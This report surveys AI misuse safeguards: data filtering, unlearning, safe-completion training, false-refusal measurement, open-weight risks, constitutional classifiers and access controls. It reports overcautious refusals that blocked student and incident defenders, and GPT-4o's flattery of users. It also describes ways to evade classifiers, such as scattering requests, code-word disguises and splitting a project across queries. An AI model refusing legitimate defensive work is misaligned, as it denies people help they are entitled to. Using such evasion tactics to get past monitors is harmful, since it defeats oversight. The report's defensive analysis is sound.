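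## Training a model to be less useful for harm

A developer that has worked out how people are likely to misuse a model can leave dangerous material out of the training text, try to erase knowledge the model has already picked up, or teach the model to decline some requests. How long each measure lasts depends heavily on whether other people can retrain the model.

### Filtering the training text

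A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in a large collection of documents. If the developer removes the documents about a subject before pretraining, the model should know little about it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tried this with biology relevant to weapons. Having a capable model read hundreds of millions of documents would cost too much, so they built a cheaper two-stage filter.

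The filter first searches each document for technical terms, which a language model listed from 24,453 documents on sensitive subjects. It keeps any document that contains fewer than two of these terms, and about 92% of the documents it searched passed this stage. The rest go to a classifier, a small language model trained on labelled examples, which estimates how likely each document is to be dangerous. The filter removes those above a threshold. A public-health leaflet that names two pathogens should pass the classifier. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model.

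O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and one on the full collection. For the strongest filter, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the word search caught, more than 8% of the collection. A weaker version used the classifier only for the last 50 billion of its 550 billion tokens. Both versions erred towards removing too much, including harmless science, but scores on general knowledge did not fall. On questions about weapons-related biology, the filtered models did no better than chance when they had to complete an answer instead of picking it from a list.

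The researchers also tested whether the models could learn the missing subject through further training, known as fine-tuning, on text about it. The filtered models showed substantial resistance over 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the parameters) and about 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards added after pretraining had generally failed within a few hundred steps.

But a filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of scientific papers, and the filtered models answered well when they were given the relevant abstract with the question. An agent that can search the web may therefore recover the information that filtering removed, at least where it is easy to find. Filtering protects best against someone who lacks the information and doesn't know where to look, and less against someone who has the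 documents and wants help understanding them.

Filtering also seems to work for removing knowledge but not for preventing bad behaviour. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to try to comply with a harmful request, whereas a technical fact comes from a small number of documents that a filter can remove.

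### Larger models and finer filters

Filtering out whole documents wastes a lot of good text, because a long and useful article can contain one dangerous paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They couldn't train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the rest of biology.

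For a given loss of medical ability, removing tokens from the training data did less damage to the model's ability in biology than removing whole documents. Filtering also had a larger effect on larger models. The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance.

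In this experiment, Rathi and Radford also found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. This is evidence against the worry that filtering may leave a model too ignorant of a subject to recognise a request it should refuse.

Results on models closer to commercial ones are more modest. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of models at Anthropic. The models' margin over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, so if guessing scores 25%, a model that had scored 55% would fall to 45%. The models kept their useful abilities. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite a test in which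 a filter had no useful effect on gpt-oss, a model whose parameters OpenAI published. They conclude that filtering out an entire scientific field tends to work better than filtering out a niche topic, and that results depend on the details of the filter. They regard hacking as an open problem because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

### Why filtered knowledge came back in biological models

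Biologists use models that learn from DNA or protein sequences much as language models learn from text. Some developers leave virus sequences out of the training data to make the models less useful for designing pathogens. This is still rare. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports safeguards of any kind in only 1.4% of notable biological models that are not language models, compared with 95% of frontier language models.

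The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found that further training could quickly restore the excluded knowledge. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, summarizing that work in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, reported that this took less than an hour on one H100, a common AI chip. They also reported useful signal in the model's internal activity before any retraining, so the filtering had apparently not removed all of it.

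*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) found a weaker recovery. It measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next item. DNA has four letters, so random guessing scores about 4. On viruses held back from the retraining, the median score fell from 3.83 to 3.55, which is still close to guessing. The retrained model had an AUROC of 0.59 when ranking mutations that help the COVID-19 virus evade immunity, where chance is 0.5 and an existing specialised tool scores 0.8.

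Neither group had an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they couldn't tell how much ability the filter had removed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) provides such a comparison for protein models. The team, which included researchers from AISI, trained filtered and unfiltered versions of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

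Filtering made the models' predictions worse for viral proteins but left those for other proteins almost unchanged, and this difference grew with model size. In the largest model, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins fell by an average of 0.124, mostly because of a single family of viruses. Further training on the removed sequences brought average performance back to the unfiltered level. The computing for this cost $47 to $79 even for the largest model. On 26 October 2026, AISI described the filter as effective and selective, but not necessarily durable.

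Measured in money, this result is close to that of *Deep Ignorance*, though the two seem to conflict. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the 10,000-step runs on the language model would cost about $50, so computing power is not much of an obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues describe those runs as a test that the filtered models largely withstood, while Maiwald and colleagues treat them as roughly what it takes to reverse the filter.

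The availability of data probably accounts for more of the difference. Most virus sequences are in public databases, where anyone can get them in a standard format. Dangerous technical text is scattered, and someone has to know which parts are right. The dataset O'Brien and colleagues used for retraining contains only fairly harmless substitutes, yet it and its companion tests cost more than $200,000 to make. They think gathering good material could require tens of thousands of dollars and expert time from an attacker. They also admit that the effect of such a dataset's quality on the result is not well understood. Their experiment began with a finished dataset, so it did not test how much the difficulty of gathering the data would hinder an attacker.

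Similarity between sequences may also matter. In the Evo 2 work, knowledge carried over from viruses in the retraining data to their close relatives. Maiwald and colleagues found little carry-over between viral families, as the model stayed about as good at the remaining families when they filtered out some. They find this encouraging for proposals to control access to the most sensitive sequences, since a model would have trouble learning about a restricted family from the unrestricted ones.

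These experiments measured prediction, not the ability to cause harm. Evo 2's predictions of mutation effects were weak, with a correlation of only about 0.2, so a model that recovers this ability still predicts poorly. Maiwald and colleagues also trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between model sizes.

Filtering training data also makes work harder for honest researchers. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) argues that keeping large amounts of data out of AI training would be more likely to hinder research, and calls it impractical because models depend on the data. The objection is stronger for biological models than for chatbots. A vaccine researcher who needs a model of viral proteins gets little use from one trained without data on viruses, whereas most chatbot users will never notice that weapons biology was left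 out of the training data.

### Why unlearning tends to be shallow

Pretraining is expensive, so a developer that discovers a dangerous ability afterwards would like to remove it without pretraining again. Unlearning methods try to remove the ability by adjusting the finished model's parameters. One of them, circuit breaking, trains the model so that its internal activity becomes scrambled when it starts to represent the dangerous subject.

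Circuit breaking works about as well as filtering on ordinary tests, and better on some multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on encyclopaedia articles unrelated to weapons. The filtered models still lacked knowledge of weapons, but circuit breaking rapidly stopped working. A company could therefore remove this safeguard by accident while adapting a model to its own documents.

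This is probably because unlearning leaves most of the knowledge in place and changes whether the model uses it. A model uses the same parameters for many subjects, so a developer can't simply delete the ones for a single subject. An adjustment small enough to spare the other subjects may only block the model's usual way of accessing the knowledge, and further training can then restore access much faster than it could teach the subject from nothing. In Rathi and Radford's tests, filtering was ten times as resistant to retraining as a leading unlearning method.

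Unlearning is still useful in combination with a filter. Filtering alone leaves a model able to use text it is given, but in the test with abstracts, filtered models that had also undergone circuit breaking mostly failed to do so. No combination withstood people who could both retrain the model and supply it with documents.

In a newer approach meant to make removal easier, the developer steers what the model learns about a dangerous subject into a small, known group of parameters during pretraining, then deletes that group before release. Maiwald and colleagues point out that the developer could then keep the complete model for trusted users and the reduced one for everyone else. With filtering, the developer would have to train two models.

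### From refusing requests to judging answers

Most developers also train a finished model to decline harmful requests. They first show it examples of good responses. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In traditional refusal training, the score depends on whether the model was right to refuse, so the model learns to either answer a request fully or decline it.

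*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure of this kind in OpenAI's o3 model. The researchers asked the model for technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. It answered fully when the request was phrased like an engineering exercise but flatly refused when the phrasing was a little more suspicious, although both versions asked for the same information. The response depended on how the person sounded, and someone with bad intentions can easily sound like an engineer.

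OpenAI changed the training for GPT-5 so that the score depends on the answer. One grader rates its safety *s* from 0 to 1, another rates its helpfulness *h* from 0 to 1, and

reward = *h* × *s*

An answer can earn helpfulness points by doing what the user asked or by offering something else useful, such as safety information or a lawful alternative. The invented scores below show how three answers to the fireworks question might compare.

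| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical instructions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General safety principles and advice to work with a licensed professional | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Because the scores are multiplied, a completely unsafe answer scores zero however helpful it is. A bare refusal scores low, so training pushes the model toward the most useful answer that stays within the rules, which OpenAI calls a safe completion. OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to match, and the test is now whether an answer would meaningfully help someone do harm. The model can give a broad overview of well-known methods when asked how car thieves work, but it refuses to give even general information to a user who announces a plan to hurt somebody.

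Yuan and colleagues isolated the effect by training two versions of a smaller model that differed only in this part of the training. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the old version's. The reviewers found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%. The remaining mistakes also tended to be less serious. On questions related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, though those two models differ in many other ways.

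The automatic grading slightly favours the new method. On its four-point scale, a bare refusal scores 1 for helpfulness by definition, and a refusal that adds some safety advice scores 2. Part of the gain of more than one point on malicious requests therefore comes from refusals that add such advice. Yuan and colleagues graded each response on its own, so their results don't show whether somebody could combine several permitted answers into a forbidden one. In the controlled comparison, they also found a small decline in safety on malicious requests about wrongdoing, although they think those failures were probably less severe.

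Other developers and researchers have moved in the same direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on safe but informative answers, and proposes a method that keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. A model that had learned to avoid questions about fires might decline to help the electronics shop's customer with the smoking charger, whereas a safe completion would tell him to unplug it if he can do so safely and keep away from it.

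### Measuring false refusals

A false refusal occurs when a model declines a legitimate request. To measure how often this happens, testers write harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They might pair "How do I stop a charger catching fire?" with "How do I make a charger catch fire in someone's flat?" A model that reacts to the word "fire" will treat the two alike, while one that understands the requests will answer the first and refuse the second.

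A model's refusal rate on harmful requests means little without its refusal rate on harmless requests that resemble them, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. Suppose model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless look-alikes, while model B refuses 95% of harmful requests and 4% of look-alikes. If a developer published only the refusal rates on harmful requests, A would look safer. On a service that receives 1,000 harmful requests and 20,000 harmless look-alikes a day, A would refuse 30 more harmful requests than B each day, but also 7,200 more harmless ones.

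| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 20 | 50 |
| Legitimate requests refused | 8,000 | 800 |

Model A stops 30 more harmful requests a day than model B, but it also turns away 7,200 more honest people. That might be worth it if each harmful request could contribute to a mass-casualty weapon, but it would not be if the requests were for help with exaggerated refund claims. Even with model B, nearly half of all refusals go to honest people, because honest requests are so much more common than harmful ones.

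The rate at which a model refuses harmless requests depends on how closely those requests resemble harmful ones, so rates from different sets of prompts aren't comparable. Counting refusals also misses safe completions that leave out what a legitimate user needed. If a chemist asks a legitimate question and gets only general principles, that doesn't count as a refusal, but the question is still unanswered. Testers therefore have to grade how much of a legitimate request the model fulfilled, as well as whether it replied.

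Yuan and colleagues' 620 prompts about biological risk included harmless ones that resemble dangerous ones. In their controlled comparison, safe-completion training raised average helpfulness across the whole set by about half a point out of four, with no loss of safety. This suggests fewer needless refusals, but the average also includes better responses to dangerous prompts, so it isn't a false-refusal rate. We found no comparison of the leading models of 2026 on a single set of paired prompts, so it is hard to check claims that one model is less prone to false refusals than another.

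### What survives when anyone can download the model

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, it gives up control of the computer that runs the model. Many safeguards depend on that control.

| Safeguard | After the parameters are public |
|---|---|
| Filters that screen requests and answers | Users can leave them out |
| Account checks and monitoring | The developer can't see most use |
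| Withdrawing or correcting the model | Existing copies remain |
| Refusal training | Remains at first, but further training can undo it |
| Unlearning | Remains at first, but even unrelated training can undo it |
| Filtering of training data | Lasts longest, but not against supplied information or determined retraining |

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

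People modify open models for harmful purposes. According to Casper and colleagues, altered versions of open image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material, and users have retrained thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Developers can't prevent this, but they can try to make it expensive and difficult.

The effect of closed models' safeguards is also partly temporary. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A developer that keeps a dangerous ability behind good safeguards may therefore give defenders about half a year to prepare.

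There is still a serious case for open release. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that open models support research, let many more people look for flaws, and make the market less concentrated. Much of the evidence about safeguards also depends on open models. Outsiders could test Evo 2's filter only because its developers had published the model's parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues released their models so that others could study how filtering affects them internally.

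Open models can also help with reliability. The electronics shop could run one on its own computers and keep the exact version it had tested, whereas a company that sells access to a model may change or withdraw it. But the shop would then be responsible for the safeguards. If it retrained the model on old customer conversations, it could accidentally weaken the refusal training, so it would have to retest the model's safety as well as its handling of refunds.

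*Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends combining openness with safeguards and with investment in society's ability to withstand misuse, rather than treating the choice as simply open or closed. Casper and colleagues suggest releasing a model in stages. A developer could first offer it through its own service, watch for unexpected uses, and publish the parameters later if the results are reassuring. This delays the benefits of openness but keeps most of them, and it lets the developer see how people use the model before taking the irreversible step of publishing the parameters. This trial period doesn't reveal what people will do once they can retrain the model, so the developer also has to test modified versions before publishing.

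## Classifiers that screen requests and answers

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can use a second program to check every request and answer. This program is usually a classifier, a model trained to sort text into allowed and forbidden categories. It can stop a harmful answer even when a jailbreak has got past the main model's refusal training, and the developer can update it without retraining the main model.

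### One request through a screened service

Suppose a chatbot service screens for chemical weapons, and a student asks it why nobody should mix bleach with other cleaning products. The scores below are invented.

1. An input classifier reads the question and scores how likely it is to be harmful, from 0 to 1. The question scores 0.02. The service blocks requests that score above 0.5, so this one goes to the model.
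2. The model starts writing its answer.
3. An output classifier updates its own score after every token. If the score passed the threshold, the service would stop the answer there.
4. The score never rises above 0.05, so the student gets the whole answer.
5. The service logs the scores, so that staff can look for mistakes and for people who keep setting off the classifiers.

The input classifier would block a plain request for a nerve agent recipe. A well-disguised request might get through, but the output classifier should cut the answer off once it begins to give the recipe.

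A service can pass a flagged request to another model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer flagged requests. If a classifier flags an honest user's request by mistake, the user still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one. For biology, Anthropic later used Claude Opus 5 as the substitute because it is capable in general but has less knowledge of biology than Fable 5.

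Screening can also hinder reliability testing. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the service refused some of their test prompts or sent them to the weaker model. Some evaluators also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic required users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days.

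### Training a classifier from written rules

Very few people ask a chatbot how to make chemical weapons, so a developer has few real examples for training a classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Anthropic generated examples from a written list of rules, called a constitution. The list covers both forbidden content, such as how to acquire or purify restricted chemicals, and allowed content, such as high-school chemistry and the properties of household products.

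A version of Claude without refusal training wrote requests under each heading, then harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers removed any refusals. They then created more examples by translating the existing ones, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier would learn to recognise a forbidden request in any of these forms. They added a pool of ordinary requests as further harmless examples and trained language models on the full set. To cover a new threat, a developer can edit the list and generate new examples.

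Training on examples of allowed content improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%. These examples help because a developer sets the classifier's threshold by how many false alarms it will tolerate. Suppose the developer tolerates wrongly blocking one in 1,000 harmless requests, and the highest-scoring one in 1,000 score above 0.9. The threshold then has to be 0.9, and an attack that scores 0.7 gets through. If better training lowers the scores of those harmless requests to 0.4, the threshold can fall to 0.4 and the classifier catches the attack.

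The output classifier's task is harder because it must judge unfinished answers. In training, each complete answer is labeled harmful or harmless, and the classifier learns to predict that label after every token. Later in training, the researchers used the highest score so far as the prediction, because a service can't reverse its decision to stop an answer. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, the classifier stopped 117 (1.17%) only after they had revealed something harmful.

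### The first detailed public test

Sharma and colleagues wanted to prevent universal jailbreaks, single methods that defeat a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. Someone trying to make a weapon needs good answers to many questions in a row, so small losses add up. In the researchers' simplified calculation, a novice using an unguarded model completes each step of a process 95% of the time. Against the classifiers, even a skilled attacker gets a detailed answer only 60% of the time and a partial one otherwise, which lowers the success rate to 77% per step. Over ten steps, the chance of finishing falls from 60% to 7%. Real steps aren't independent, and a novice who fails can ask again, so the calculation only illustrates the principle.

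For the main test, the researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. No report contained more than five answers with full detail.

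One report seemed to succeed only because a software error let the service send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Developers therefore have to test the whole service as well as the classifier.

The researchers also replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts with different safeguards switched on. An unguarded model gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and a model with ordinary refusal training to about 14%. An input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and both classifiers together cut it to 0.5%. The sample includes many clumsy attempts, so these averages don't show how often the best attacks would succeed.

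The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The researchers then built a more practical version that screened only for chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 ordinary ones. It also increased computing costs by 23.7%. The classifiers were smaller than the main model, but they had to process all the same input, which averaged more than 19,000 tokens per conversation in the cost estimate.

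The paper's best-known figures therefore describe two systems. People attacked the first for thousands of hours without defeating it, but it was unusable as a product, and the usable version had faced only automated attacks. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public demonstration soon afterwards, in which people tested a system meant to block questions about chemical weapons. In a week, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

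Anthropic points out that the demonstration made attacks easier than they would be in practice. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in a live service it could have fixed weaknesses as people found them. Even so, the classifiers only delayed determined attackers.

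### What the 2026 system changed

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) began by attacking the earlier design and found two general weaknesses. Attackers could get a harmful request past the input classifier by scattering it in pieces through a long, harmless-looking text. They could also have the model disguise its answer with code words, which made the answer look harmless to an output classifier that did not receive the question.

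The new design uses an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. Scattered pieces tend to become recognisable when the model puts them back together, and code words are easier to spot next to the question that introduced them. But this classifier used 50% more compute than the earlier pair, so the researchers put a check that needs little compute in front of it and sent on only the suspicious exchanges. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to a 2001 program for detecting objects in pictures, which used a quick test to discard most of the negative cases.

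In the final system, the lightweight check is a linear probe. The main model produces thousands of internal numbers for each token it writes. The probe multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. This adds almost no computation, because the model has already calculated the numbers. For one mid-sized open model, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word would not trigger it.

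When the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, which cuts the compute that classifier uses by a factor of 18 compared with running it on all traffic.

The researchers compared four designs. They counted a serious weakness whenever one attack got more than five of eight test questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

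| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Share of ordinary traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found | Attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

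The clearest gain is the drop in computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses roughly 1% as much computing as the model it protects, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

Refusals fell by about a third in a like-for-like comparison. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the earlier design refused 0.073% of traffic, and the final design refused 0.05%. Anthropic reports a drop of 87%, but its starting figure of 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper, which used different classifiers and a small sample. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

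The evidence for greater robustness is promising but limited. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, but would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The campaigns also differed in their questions, rewards and the models under attack.

No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in 1,736 hours. None had found one for the third design either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the final system could have similar weaknesses that the participants missed.

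Attacks that get past the classifiers may still yield poorer answers. Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguising methods to a set of difficult science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. They find the gap between the two methods worrying, because it suggests that attackers could develop a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

### Why most flags are false alarms

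Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That gives 95 true flags and about 10,000 false ones, so

share of flags that are right = 95 ÷ (95 + 10,000) = 0.9%

Harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 100,000 to one, so a classifier that wrongly flags even a tiny fraction of them will produce far more false flags than correct ones. Catching more of the harmful conversations barely raises the share of flags that are correct. If a classifier caught all 100 harmful conversations among 10 million harmless ones, but also flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones, only about 1% of its flags would be correct.

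Now suppose a second check looks at the flagged conversations and keeps 95% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones. About 90 true flags and 100 false ones remain, so

share of flags that are right = 90 ÷ (90 + 100) = 47%

However, the service now catches 90 harmful conversations instead of 95. The second check can't recover the five that the first one missed, so designers give the first check a low threshold for flagging.

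This calculation assumes that the second check's errors don't depend on the first's. They probably do, because if one classifier wrongly flags a question about pesticide poisoning, another may well do the same. If the second check kept 20% of the false flags instead of 1%, about 2,000 would remain and only 4% of flags would be correct.

Two checks that work differently should share fewer mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, even though all were trained on similar examples. They measured this on attempted attacks, so it mainly shows that the probe and the classifier miss different attacks, and is weaker evidence that they raise different false alarms.

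When harmful requests are rare, even a good cascade can be wrong about most of what it blocks. At its real rates, the final system would send on about 550,000 of 10 million conversations and block about 5,000. If 100 of the 10 million were harmful and it caught them all, 98% of its blocks would still be mistakes. That may be acceptable when a block only denies somebody one answer, but a single flag would be a very poor reason to ban an account.

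### Narrow harms and dual-use work

Screening works best when a developer can describe the harm precisely and few legitimate requests resemble harmful ones. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to ask a public chatbot how to make a nerve agent, so a classifier can block the subject with little effect on other users. People whose legitimate work is close to a prohibited subject are more likely to be blocked. The 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. They also blocked 3.4% of ordinary users' chemistry questions, in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself refused. The added refusals were about nine times as common for these questions as for traffic in general. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes, which suggests that some of the mistakes resulted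 from limited ability in chemistry.

Better classifiers help less in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. Suppose 1,000 people upload the same malicious program and ask how it works, and 990 of them are protecting a network. A classifier that sees only that text has to give every request the same score, so the service must either turn away the 990 defenders or help the other ten people. Separating dual-use requests like these requires information from outside the text, such as who is asking.

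Defenders often have to attempt attacks themselves. In InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the chief scientist of the security company NCC Group explains that it is almost impossible to confirm that a suspected flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. An engineer may therefore need a working attack to decide how urgently to repair the flaw and to check that the repair works.

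*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) measured refusals across 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The model refused 12.2% of the requests outright. The rate was 34.3% for analysing malicious software and 43.8% for making systems more secure, but zero for reading activity logs. The model was 2.72 times as likely to refuse requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", even when the students explained that they were defending. The refusals came from the model itself rather than a separate classifier, but a classifier that relied on the same words would make the same mistakes.

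The problem also occurs during real attacks. In 2026, intruders broke into OpenCode, an open-source coding platform, and kept up their attack for two days. According to 72news.ru's *Нейросети отказались расследовать хакерские атаки из-за систем защиты* (2026), which relays a report by Axios, AI models helped the defenders at first, but safety systems began to block requests when the defenders uploaded code that might be malicious. OpenCode had to get special access to a less restricted OpenAI programme to continue. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, argues that such restrictions slow down defenders while their adversaries work unrestricted.

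Developers accept some false alarms deliberately. For Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model was more capable, and said that its classifiers would continue to block some harmless work. These classifiers raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. At Fable 5's launch, its safeguards on all subjects together triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

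### Harm split across many requests

Screening is also weak when somebody divides a harmful project into individually harmless questions. Suppose a process depends on 20 facts found in ordinary textbooks, and somebody asks for one a day in separate conversations. The classifier might give each question a harm score of only 0.05. A threshold low enough to catch these questions would also block many students.

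The exchange classifier can process a whole conversation, so it may detect when the answers start to add up to a recipe, but it can't detect one that the user puts together later on paper.

Another option is to check the topic first. Cunningham and colleagues describe a two-stage OpenAI system in which the first classifier detects only whether content is about biology, and any that is goes to a second check that uses more compute. Innocent phrasing is less likely to hide a request from the first classifier, because the subject is still biology. But harmless content such as biology homework also goes to the second check, which has the same difficulty with innocent phrasing if it judges each conversation separately.

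Splitting a project also makes the attacker's work harder, because they have to know which questions to ask and how the answers fit together. Some participants in the 2025 test scored well by rewording harmful questions as general ones, but Sharma and colleagues judged many of the resulting answers much less useful than an unguarded model's. These difficulties hinder novices more than trained people, who can fill the gaps themselves. To detect a split project, a developer has to link conversations from the same account over days or weeks, and even then it will miss any parts the person asked another company's model about.

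## Access limits, monitoring of use and response to abuse

Developers have to look beyond individual requests to catch someone like the man who claimed refunds from thirty accounts. So they also control who may use a model, watch what each account does over time, and act against people who abuse it.

### Releasing one model with two sets of safeguards

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group first and widens access later. Anthropic did this with Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that it could help attackers as much as defenders. In April 2026 the company gave an early version to around 40 organisations that maintain critical infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *What is Claude Fable 5?*, and in June it planned to add another 150. Early access was meant to let these organisations repair their systems before criminals had a comparable tool.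 Jacobs writes in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* that users reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems.

This head start was less useful to those outside the programme. The partners had signed non-disclosure agreements, so an outside hospital might not have heard about a threat that a partner had discovered. A US congressman asked Anthropic to reconsider, and in May the company let partners share such information with outsiders, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Anthropic allows Mythos users to share cyber threats*. Anthropic said the partners had originally asked for confidentiality.

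Since June, Anthropic has released models of this class in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 is more permissive for approved work and was available only to certain US organisations at its launch in September, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

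OpenAI split access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way that month. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Only a small group of testers could use the model's full abilities while OpenAI planned wider access through a programme called Daybreak.

A developer that splits a release like this has to train only one model. But the public version still contains the dangerous abilities, so anyone who gets past its safeguards gains much of what the restricted version offers.

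### Identity checks and rate limits

A classifier couldn't distinguish the 990 defenders from the ten attackers who uploaded the same malicious program, but a person who checks their employers and professional records might. If this vetting admits 90% of the defenders and 10% of the attackers, 891 defenders and one attacker get help, while the other 99 defenders don't.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), proposes tiers of this kind for AI tools used in biology. It covers how to rate a tool's risk, which users count as legitimate and how to verify them. NTI also values managed access because it makes later oversight possible. Oversight is still needed after vetting because someone can steal a vetted scientist's password, or the scientist might be the attacker.

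A rate limit caps how much an account can do in a given time. Suppose a jailbreak works once in 1,000 attempts on average, and a service suspends an account for the rest of the day after 20 flagged requests. An attacker would need about 50 days to succeed with one account, but only about a day with 50 accounts. The limit therefore achieves little if opening an account takes only an email address, and works much better if each account needs a verified identity.

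Identity checks put users' privacy at risk, because the developer or a contractor has to handle documents that are a target for thieves. The checks also deter people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as someone asking how to leave a violent partner. A developer can reduce both problems by asking for documents only when a user wants access to a model's riskiest abilities.

### Who loses access

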